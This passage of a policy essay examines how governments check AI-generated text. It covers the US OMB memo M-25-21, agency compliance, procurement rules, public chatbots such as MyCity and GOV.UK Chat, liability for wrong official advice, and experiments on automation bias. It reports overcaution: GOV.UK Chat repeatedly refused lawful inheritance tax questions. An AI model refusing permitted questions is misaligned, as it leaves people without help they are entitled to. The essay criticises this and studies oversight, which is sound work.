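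Suppose 12 of the 200 drafts (6%) omit something important. To interpret that figure, the hospital needs to know how often doctors' own notes do the same. If doctors writing unaided leave something important out of their notes for 18 of the same appointments, the tool is an improvement. The hospital should also count omissions after doctors have edited the drafts, since other staff will rely on the edited notes.

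M-25-21 requires none of these steps. A manager at the hospital could read twenty drafts without the recordings, and it would be hard to prove that the hospital had broken the rule.

The second practice is an AI impact assessment, which the hospital must complete before it deploys the tool. It covers the expected benefit compared with the current process, the quality of the data and the model, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who was not involved in developing the tool must review the assessment and identify any concerns or gaps. An official then signs to accept the risk.

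The reviewer might comment that none of the 200 patients spoke through an interpreter. That comment goes into the file and to the official who accepts the risk, but the official can sign anyway. The reviewer doesn't have to rerun the test or read any of the notes. OMB also encourages agencies to leave the decision to someone accountable for the outcome of the use. Here that could be the head of the clinic, who understands the work but may also have asked for the tool.

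### Checks once the tool is in use

The third practice is ongoing monitoring. Agencies must conduct testing and periodic human review "where feasible", and design the monitoring to detect changes in the system or in how people use it. For the scribe, a nurse could compare a sample of signed notes with their recordings each month. But if the hospital deletes every recording once the doctor signs, perhaps to protect patients' privacy, nobody can check later whether the notes left anything out.

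The hospital should also rerun its original 200 recordings whenever the vendor changes the model. A new version might write shorter, clearer notes and omit something important from 22 of them instead of 12. A single doctor would probably not notice the increase.

The memo requires the impact assessment to include procedures for reassessing the tool after a "significant modification", meaning one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. But the hospital often can't tell whether an update is that significant until it repeats the test. Staying on one version of the model reduces the problem. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models so that it can "trust exactly what these models are going to produce", an official told the conference that Will covered. This prevents surprise updates, although the same model can still write a different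 note from the same recording.

The fourth practice is training, which staff who operate the AI must have so that they can interpret and act on its output. It should be specific to the system and how they use it. The State Department now gives new foreign service officers a module on which AI tools to use and how not to use them, according to Will. A general course like that would not be enough for the hospital doctors who use the scribe. They would need to see real drafts with missing allergies and doses so that they know what errors to look for. The memo also calls for "assessment" of operators, which could mean a short quiz or practice drafts with deliberate omissions.

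The fifth practice is human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". The system must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, where practicable. The simplest fail-safe for the scribe would keep a draft out of the patient's record until a doctor signs it. A stronger one would make the doctor confirm the patient's allergies and medicines in separate fields before signing, to draw attention to the most dangerous omissions. Either could probably satisfy the memo, since OMB doesn't define "suitable" or specify what the doctor must compare the draft with.

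Sixth, people affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal negative impacts, "when appropriate". An agency can use an existing appeals process. The hospital might argue that a note isn't a decision, or point to its usual procedure for correcting records. Either way, the patient has to find the error first. A patient reading their own record may well spot an illness they never had, but is less likely to notice a missing sentence about penicillin. M-25-21 also doesn't require the hospital to tell patients that AI drafted the note.

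The last practice requires the agency to give users and the public a way to comment on the tool, where appropriate, and to use their feedback. The hospital could put a button for reporting errors beside each draft, though busy doctors would probably just fix the text. Comparing each draft with its signed version would reveal more. If doctors keep adding allergies by hand, the tool is probably omitting them. This method finds only the omissions that doctors catch, so it can't replace the comparison with recordings.

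### What the memo leaves open

Two hospitals could do very different amounts of checking and both report that they had completed all seven practices. One tests the scribe on 500 recordings, decides in advance to reject it if more than 2% of drafts contain a serious omission, and compares 100 signed notes with their recordings every month. The other has a manager read twenty drafts, tells doctors to be careful, and investigates complaints.

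Both can do so because M-25-21 sets no error threshold, minimum sample size or share of outputs to review, and has no rule on checking text against its source. Agencies need a plan to stop using high-impact AI that isn't performing at "an appropriate level", but they choose that level themselves.

Friedler and Selbst make the best case for this generality. They point out that federal agencies use AI for purposes as different as detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' risk of suicide. OMB's single technical office could not oversee thousands of such uses, and the agencies have the relevant expertise. OMB also has to be able to check compliance without that expertise, so the duties it sets for agencies mostly concern procedures rather than results.

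OMB could not sensibly set one error rate for everything. A 2% omission rate might be acceptable in notes on routine vaccinations but disastrous in notes on chemotherapy doses. It would not apply at all to a bullfrog detector. A limit that seemed strict when OMB wrote the memo might also seem lax after a year or two of better models.

But the same generality lets an agency comply without learning how often its tool is wrong. It can choose a pass mark after seeing the results, so the tool will always pass. Writing about discrimination, Friedler and Selbst warn that the memo's duty to "implement appropriate mitigations" is similarly vague, and lets officials argue that they have complied while resisting substantive changes.

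Government work is varied, which is a good reason for OMB not to set a maximum error rate itself. It could instead require each agency to state before testing which errors it will count, how it will find them and the highest rate it will accept, and then to publish the result. This rule would work for both bullfrogs and clinical notes. Agencies would have more work, and vendors may not like having their error rates published, but outsiders could use the results to tell the two hospitals apart.

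### Stricter testing under the 2024 memo

M-24-10, the Biden administration's memo, set no numerical thresholds either, but OMB expected more from the tests. The table compares the duties that matter most for checking generated text.

| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for testing | As close as possible to real use, with feedback from staff and people affected | Tests and plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes |
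| Result needed | Evidence that the AI will bring the expected benefits and that the agency has sufficiently reduced the risks; otherwise the agency should not use it | None specified |
| Independent check | The Chief AI Officer, an AI board or a testing office reviews the test results and impact assessment to ensure that the system works | An internal reviewer comments on the impact assessment |
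| Retesting | At least yearly and after significant modifications | On the agency's own schedule, with procedures for significant modifications |
| Training | Covers automation bias | Covers interpreting and acting on outputs |

The most important change for the scribe is probably the one to the independent check. In 2024 the reviewer had to examine the test results and judge whether the tool worked and whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Now the reviewer only has to identify concerns in the impact assessment. An agency can still ask for the broader review, and a good reviewer would request the test results anyway.

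The old memo also required more evidence that AI was the right choice. If an agency could not measure the benefits, its analysis was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The new memo calls only for a comparison with existing processes.

### Pilots, waivers and switching off

An agency can avoid some or all of the minimum practices by running a pilot. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the Chief AI Officer must certify it. When possible, people must be able to opt in and out, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

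Some exemption makes sense, because the hospital needs drafts from real appointments to test the scribe properly. It might let ten doctors use the tool for three months and allow any patient to refuse. But OMB doesn't define "limited", so another hospital could give its tool to a hundred doctors with no fixed end date and still call it a pilot. The 2024 memo's exemption was narrower, covering the evaluation of products for purchase and testing needed to meet the memo's own requirements.

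The Chief AI Officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular tool. To do so, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment, that following the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision and must recertify the waiver every year. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, as far as the law allows.

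The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected to the same test in the draft of the 2024 memo. It feared that officers would meet the standard too easily and that the public would never learn of the waivers. The summaries address the second concern, but agencies still approve their own waivers.

Agencies have hardly used waivers so far. In April 2026, FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. It had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it didn't class the tool as high-impact. Agencies may have little need for waivers because reclassifying a tool, as Energy did with Copilot, is easier and makes all seven practices optional.

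If a high-impact use doesn't comply and has no exemption, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI functionality. The hospital could turn off the drafting feature and keep the rest of its records software, but doctors would need another way to write their notes that same day. The 2024 memo let agencies ask OMB for an extension of up to a year, but M-25-21 has no such provision.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

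Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices for their high-impact uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their inventories.

The Department of Veterans Affairs said it had complied. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Labor also reported full compliance. It had one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information, and said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements.

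Other agencies had more left to do. NASA said it had proper safeguards for its only high-impact use, but its inventory showed that it had not finished the independent review or the monitoring procedures. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. On a strict reading, the memo required both agencies to stop using these tools or waive the missing practices. At the State Department, two high-impact uses met some of the requirements, but neither entry described an appeals process. The omission could be legitimate, since appeals are necessary only "when appropriate", but the department should have explained why they weren't appropriate here.

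The departments of Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Justice, Transportation and Commerce had posted no update. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept the shutdown as an excuse because "people knew this deadline was coming up".

DHS posted its update in July and filled in most of the missing fields, according to FedScoop. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT asked what had been happening with those tools since April, when the department should have stopped using any that did not comply. Mobile Fortify, one of the department's best-known tools, is an app that lets officers photograph people to confirm their identity. FedScoop had reported in January that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using the app before finishing its impact assessment.

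The July update also shows how an agency can use the pilot exemption. ICE reclassified a licence plate reader from deployed back to pilot, although DHS said the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". It may have scaled the tool back, but it gave no explanation.

Those old entries are also a reason to be cautious about Veterans Affairs, because an agency can fill in a field without finishing the work. The department's 90 uses don't include its chat assistants, VA GPT and Copilot Chat.

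The most relevant entry for generated text is ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews. The July inventory says ICE has used it since June 2025, but the January version listed it as not yet deployed. Tom Bowman of CDT praised the new entry's detail on the tool's risks but objected that ICE had used the tool for a year before the public could learn of it.

DHS has since allowed its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). OMB's conditions presumably still apply when the officer waives one of the seven practices. The same week that Wilkinson's article appeared, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's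 minimal transparency standards.

The status of the other late agencies is less clear. Before the deadline, FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported that parts of the Justice Department had not finished their assessments but said they were working on them. It is uncertain whether they have finished since then, whether NASA has completed its review, whether State has set up appeals, or whether Health and Human Services has documented its safeguards.

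### What purchasing rules and NIST guidance add on accuracy

Agencies buy many of their generative tools, so what they can check depends partly on the contract. Friedler and Selbst quote OMB's 2025 purchasing memo, M-25-22, which requires contracts for high-impact uses to ensure compliance with the minimum practices. In M-25-21, OMB also encourages agencies to test purchased AI in real-world conditions, monitor it after the purchase, and make sure vendors don't train their systems on the test data. The hospital could therefore keep some of its recordings from the vendor and require notice before the vendor changes the model. Neither memo requires vendors to promise a particular error rate.

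OMB issued a separate memo on buying language models, M-26-04, in December 2025. It carries out an executive order that requires the models agencies buy to follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A truth-seeking model is supposed to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. If a patient mumbles the dose of a medicine, a draft that marks the dose as unclear would fit this principle better than one that guesses. But the principle offers little protection against omissions such as the missing penicillin reaction.

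The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has proposed its own clause. The first version, released on 6 March 2026, would have applied to all contracts for AI capabilities and covered performance standards, data rights and security, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Industry objected strongly, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) recounts, and GSA published a revised version on 17 June.

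The revised clause applies only to GSA contracts under which a language model will process government data, but its obligations are more detailed and easier to enforce, according to the law firm PilieroMazza (2026). The clause would probably cover the scribe if the hospital bought it through GSA, since the scribe processes recordings of patients. It would mostly protect those recordings, though, and do less to ensure that the notes are right. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) lists the clause's subjects as data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development. GSA took comments until 3 August and may adopt the clause through formal rulemaking or as a deviation from its existing purchasing rules, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026).

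The 2024 generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes technical standards and guidance, comes closer to a rule on checking sources. It treats fabrication, which it calls confabulation, as a distinct risk. It suggests that organisations verify the sources and citations in generated text before deployment and during monitoring, and warns them not to judge a system from anecdotal tests. A clinical note has no citations, so the equivalent would be to compare it with the recording.

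NIST's guidance is voluntary, however, and its general framework for AI risk "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Friedler and Selbst point out that an organisation willing to accept high risks could follow the framework while doing little or nothing to reduce them. M-24-10 encouraged agencies to use the framework, but M-25-21 doesn't mention it. The hospital could still write NIST's suggestions and a maximum omission rate into its contract, and the vendor would then have to meet both.

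## Chatbots that answer the public directly

When a government chatbot answers a member of the public, no official reads the answer first. A doctor can correct a drafted note before signing it, and a benefits officer can open the file behind a summary. But if a café owner asks a city's chatbot whether they can refuse cash, only the owner can check the answer, and they asked because they didn't know the rule. The city has to rely on testing before launch, limits on what the chatbot will answer, and monitoring afterwards.

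### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website in autumn 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised it would give trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages.

In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, asked the chatbot the sort of questions that landlords and employers ask, and compared the answers with the law. Its article *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* reports that the chatbot wrongly answered that restaurants could refuse cash, employers could take workers' tips, and landlords could reject tenants who paid with housing vouchers. One reporter got the right answer about vouchers, but ten colleagues who asked the same question all got the wrong one.

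The mayor, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot online while staff worked on it. The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. As a result, the chatbot left some questions unanswered that it should have answered. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a review of 48 such questions, 23 of which the chatbot had failed to answer, including some about applying for childcare. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" got no useful answer, while "5 year old kid" got a detailed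 one. The auditors pointed out that this sensitivity to small changes in wording could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

City officials told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors replied that the city had divided by the number of prompts in its records instead of the number of questions people asked. Using the number of questions, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The city had also left out answers that its own staff had marked "Room for Improvement".

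In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that ending it could save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build.

### The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot

The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes, introduced a chatbot called Charlie in 2020. In 2025 the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, asked Charlie six questions. It answered two correctly, while other publicly available AI tools answered five correctly.

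This result attracted a lot of attention, but six questions are too few to measure accuracy. Two right answers out of six are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Hogan's explanation to a parliamentary committee is more useful than the score. She said the agency had given Charlie only general information on personal income tax, so it did poorly on questions about business taxes (openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). The version she tested also followed rules rather than using generative AI, as CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) points out.

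Her office tested the agency's human staff much more thoroughly, with 167 phone calls. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), staff accurately answered only 17% of general questions about individual taxes, compared with 56% for benefits and 54% for business taxes. Callers who chose to speak to someone waited about half an hour on average. A chatbot that is wrong fairly often could still be an improvement on these phone lines, but measuring the difference would require putting the same questions to both.

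In November 2025 the agency replaced Charlie's scripted answers with generative AI. It had planned to increase the number of web pages the chatbot could use from 6,000 to more than 18,000, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). Tests before release suggested that about 90% of answers were accurate. Nardi (2025), in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, reports that the agency could not give a precise figure for live use without reviewing every transcript. But experts could get a good estimate by grading a random sample of a few hundred answers, a small number compared with the more than 18 million questions people have asked Charlie since its launch.

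### GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) took much longer to release its chatbot. It built a prototype in July 2023 and first tested it in three internal phases, in which colleagues from across government tried to make it misbehave. A dozen users tried it next, and then GDS invited 1,000, according to its *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

Two larger pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a mobile app over four weeks. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published government guidance, so an answer that addressed only half of a question usually failed. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the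 earliest benchmark to 90%.

The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies only to questions it answered, about 79% of people with an in-scope question got an accurate answer.

GDS released the chatbot quietly to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and the chatbot's performance matched that in the latest pilot (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). At 90% accuracy, up to 1,500 answers would have fallen short of the standard. The app had 563,000 registered users by then (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). In July the chatbot was still available only in the app, though GDS planned to start testing it on the main website later in the year.

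Average accuracy across all topics can hide weak ones. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested the chatbot on common tax questions in May 2026 and found lower accuracy than GDS had, though with a much smaller sample. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes one case in which the chatbot answered that no capital gains tax would arise if someone gave a house to their sister. UK tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe a lot of tax. Tax is among the subjects people ask about most, so GDS should publish accuracy by topic.

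Canada has tested a similar government-wide chatbot, AI Answers. The Government of Canada (2025) reports 95% accuracy in its second trial, but graders judged only 80.5% of answers fully correct and useful. Either figure could be reported as the success rate, so agencies that publish one should explain whether incomplete answers count as errors.

### What the available controls miss

All three chatbots were meant to answer from official pages. GOV.UK Chat's software splits the pages into sections, finds those closest in meaning to the question, and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer only from them. As with a summary, having the source text in the input should make fabrication less likely. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) credits the instructions and a structured format for the inputs with much of the improvement in accuracy.

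But the chatbot will repeat a mistake on an official page. During the AI Answers trials, Canada's employment department found outdated instructions for submitting forms on its website. The search can also return a section with the general rule but not the exception. GOV.UK Chat doesn't use the detailed manuals of HMRC, the UK tax authority, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), so it can't reliably supply an exception that appears only there.

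A chatbot that has the right documents can still give wrong answers. Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, built a small chatbot of the same type as New York's MyCity and got accurate answers to some of the questions that MyCity had gotten wrong. He told The Markup, in an interview that Nieman Lab republished, that being right most of the time isn't hard but reaching 100% is almost impossible.

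A second control is to show the source, so the user can compare the answer with the official page. This works well against fabrication if the user follows the link. It works less well when the answer sounds complete, because the user may stop reading before reaching the link. LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a winter heating payment. The answer began with a confident no, and only later suggested checking whether the person's income was over the threshold. The threshold is £35,000 of total taxable income, so someone with the same pension and £5,000 of taxable rental income would have to repay. Links can also be too general. In the AI Answers trials, graders most often complained that a citation led to a topic page instead of the page the user needed.

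Designers can also make a chatbot refuse certain questions. GOV.UK Chat sorts each question by type before answering, blocks inappropriate ones, and runs a separate check on the answer before the user sees it. It declines to give advice. But a question can look general when its answer depends on the person's circumstances, as with the house and the sister. The chatbot may then answer when it should have refused or asked for more details.

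A chatbot can also refuse too often. A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked GOV.UK Chat several times how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and never got an answer, although lawful ways to do so are well known. A refusal is safer than a wrong answer if the person then finds the right one elsewhere, but not much safer if they give up, so agencies should count wrong refusals alongside wrong answers when they test chatbots.

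Users of the CRA's chatbot who have signed in to their tax account can ask for a live agent, who receives a summary of the conversation. GDS is working on a similar handover. Handover helps people who know they haven't got what they need, but someone given a clear, confident and wrong answer has no reason to ask for a human. Staff also need to be able to answer questions that the chatbot can't. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services*, its live chat agents can't help with business income, rental income or capital gains, and refer those questions to the phone lines.

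Monitoring that depends on complaints similarly misses some errors. MyCity received more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 users rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. The auditors emphasised that this was 71% of the ratings, while the city preferred to divide the complaints by all the answers, which gave about 2%. Neither number measures accuracy, because users who believed a wrong answer may well have rated it as helpful. To measure accuracy, an agency has to have experts grade a random sample of real conversations, including those that nobody complained about.

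### The stakes when no agency decides anything

The US government launched a general chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. The administration wants it to become the main portal for federal services, according to Washenko's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (2026). The chatbot draws on more than 29,000 official sources and answers questions about benefits and eligibility, but can't yet file applications (The News International, *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services*, 2026).

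Suppose a chatbot like this wrongly tells a parent that they can't get food assistance because they own a car. The parent doesn't apply, so they get no letter giving reasons and have no decision to appeal. A claimant whom an official wrongly turns down at least knows about the decision and can challenge it. If the chatbot instead encourages someone who doesn't qualify, that person wastes some time applying and an official corrects the error.

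The most dangerous wrong answers are often those that tell people they don't need to do anything. The answers about the house and the heating payment are also like this. An agency could have its software detect such answers and check them more strictly, or always add the one condition that most often changes the result.

It is unclear whether OMB's high-impact category covers the parent's case. The entry on benefits includes people's ability to apply, and a person who believes they are ineligible is unlikely to apply. But the list covers AI only when its output is a principal basis for an agency's decision or action, and the decision not to apply was the parent's own. As with the press release about a food recall, one could argue that giving the answer is itself an agency action. That reading fits the entry's purpose better, but an agency that wants to avoid the category's duties, including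 testing before deployment, can reasonably defend the narrower reading. The agency's argument would be much weaker if the chatbot also helped the parent fill in the application, because officials would then decide the claim from what the chatbot had helped to write.

The entry on translation applies when responses are legally binding or when the exchange directly informs a decision, so it doesn't cover a general answer in Spanish, even if a mistranslated date makes someone miss a deadline. Governments have dealt with this risk differently. According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat offers no translation because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers will be accurate. AI Answers translates the question into English and the answer back. In its second trial, graders scored 94 answers in 22 other languages and found a similar spread of scores to those in English and French.

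### Who pays for wrong official advice

General answers don't bind the government, so they fall outside the first half of the translation entry, and the person who relies on a wrong answer usually bears the loss.

The leading American case is *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his pension. The office gave him an out-of-date rule. He took on extra work, earned more than the current rule allowed, and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court ruled against him because, under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law, so an official's mistake can't authorise a payment that a statute forbids. The Court left open whether wrong advice might ever bind the government in cases that don't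 involve paying out public money.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) had the opposite outcome, but it involved a private company. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had been negligent and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the argument that the company wasn't responsible for its chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

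Unlike Richmond, who wanted a payment that the statute denied him, Moffatt asked for compensation for careless advice. A claim like Moffatt's against a US federal agency would still probably fail, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some negligence claims against the government, excludes those arising from misrepresentation. At a panel in March 2024, the New York commissioner responsible for the MyCity chatbot alluded to the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." He was talking about losing people's trust, but governments are also much less likely than companies to have to pay compensation.

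Users elsewhere are not much better off. In Britain, wrong advice binds HMRC only if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. Which? thinks a GOV.UK Chat user is unlikely to meet this test, because the app repeatedly tells people to check the official guidance. In Canada, a tax lawyer told reporters that people who file incorrectly after bad advice from a CRA call centre have no legal recourse (CJME).

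The Supreme Court gave a serious argument for protecting governments in this way in *Richmond*. It warned that if every official's mistake could cost the Treasury money, agencies would cut back on the information they give. Most people who ask a question get some benefit from the answer, and they would lose it. But the argument is weaker for a chatbot than for a clerk, because an agency can test a chatbot on thousands of questions and switch off the topics it handles badly, which would be a good result.

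### What a disclaimer changes

The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot page ends its warning with "Use this information at your own risk." A disclaimer like this reduces the harm from wrong answers only if it makes people check them. Suppose 1,000 people get a wrong answer about a tax deadline, and the warning leads 300 of them to find the correct date on the official page. The other 700 still miss the deadline, and the warning weakens their case for getting the fine cancelled.

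GDS found that users expected warnings and appreciated being able to check answers at the source, so the 300 may fairly reflect what a well-designed warning can do. But a user who follows the advice fully has to read the official guidance every time, so the chatbot saves them only the search. Soma called it "absurd" to present facts as sourced and then ask people to double-check all of them. The agency gets the savings from shorter phone queues whether or not people check.

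An agency could lower the stakes by accepting part of the loss itself. It can't pay a benefit that the law forbids, but it may be able to waive a penalty when someone shows that they followed the chatbot's answer. Congress already requires the Internal Revenue Service to cancel a penalty caused by its own wrong written advice, if the taxpayer asked in writing and gave accurate information. It is uncertain whether a typed question to a chatbot would qualify. Users would also need proof of what the chatbot told them. GOV.UK Chat saves conversations for only 90 days, and a penalty can arrive later than that, so LITRG advises people to take screenshots.

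## What human reviewers catch and miss

When generated text goes to an official rather than straight to the public, most rules rely on that official to catch the errors. Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), before ChatGPT existed, that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. He concluded that requiring human oversight gives agencies a false sense of security and lets them adopt flawed systems while avoiding responsibility for the harm.

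One reason reviewers fail is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias leads people to act on wrong advice, such as an invented diagnosis, and to overlook problems the system doesn't flag, such as a missing deadline.

Experiments since 2021 support much of Green's argument, but they also show that people with help from a good AI system often make fewer mistakes overall than people working alone. People with this help still accept many of the system's errors, including some they would have avoided by themselves.

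### Three kinds of review

A caseworker who reviews a one-page summary of a sixty-page disability file could be doing any of three things.

- **Approving the draft:** reading the page and signing it unless something looks wrong.
- **Comparing it with its sources:** opening the file and checking the summary against it.
- **Deciding independently first:** reading the file and recording a view before seeing the summary.

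Approving the AI's output after only reading it might take two minutes, but this catches only errors visible in the text, such as a 34-year-old claimant who retired in 1990. It would miss an invented herniated disc, which looks normal in the text. Comparing the output with the source records can reveal the invention but takes much longer. Having the reviewer decide before seeing the output saves almost no time. If a rule requires only "human review", a busy office can comply with the two-minute approval.

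### Experiments with known errors

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested something close to approval. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people with benefits such as food assistance. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food assistance rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%. The researchers asked everyone not to look anything up, so the caseworkers could judge a suggestion only by what they already knew.

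The control group got 49% of the answers right, while caseworkers with suggestions averaged 70%. Even the worst chatbots, which were 53% to 73% accurate, raised the score to 57%. The table shows how individual suggestions affected answers to the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Question difficulty | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
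|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

The most worrying mistakes were on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer unaided but many got wrong when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer. Caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. They said they followed about 70% of suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. As a result, they rejected good advice too, and got only 65% of hard questions right when every suggestion was correct.

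Officials with a policy manual and time to consult it might do better, but access to reference works did not fully protect physicians from AI errors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group with error-free recommendations.

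Those averages cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by more than 20 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but even very experienced reviewers often do. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The radiologists were rating images rather than reading generated text,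 but they could check the suggestions against the mammograms throughout.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. This is the most direct figure for generated text, and editing a draft letter to a claimant is similar work. But none of these experiments tested civil servants, so an agency can't assume that its own staff would do as badly or any better.

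Larger errors are easier to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos detected 29% of planted two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Generated text tends to contain errors that are harder to catch, because a model's mistakes usually resemble correct answers. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders said that misleading case summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. Good style can hide even serious errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models wrote judgments for a Polish legal exam. The jury at first thought the judgments looked legally valid, although the models often cited statutes that didn't exist or didn't apply.

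The best trial of one obvious possible remedy, having reviewers decide before they see the AI's opinion, is inconclusive. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American clinicians diagnose written cases. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference small enough to be chance. Without AI, clinicians scored 75%. But the researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored nearly 90%, so deferring to it was a good strategy. The trial therefore measured how well clinicians used good advice in each order. An agency worried about bad advice would have to repeat the trial with errors in the AI's opinion.

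### Warnings, source links and time

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which a warning made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI system's mistakes in a simulated medical task, apparently regardless of the type of error. But a standard notice that "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every draft, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide which drafts to check against the file.

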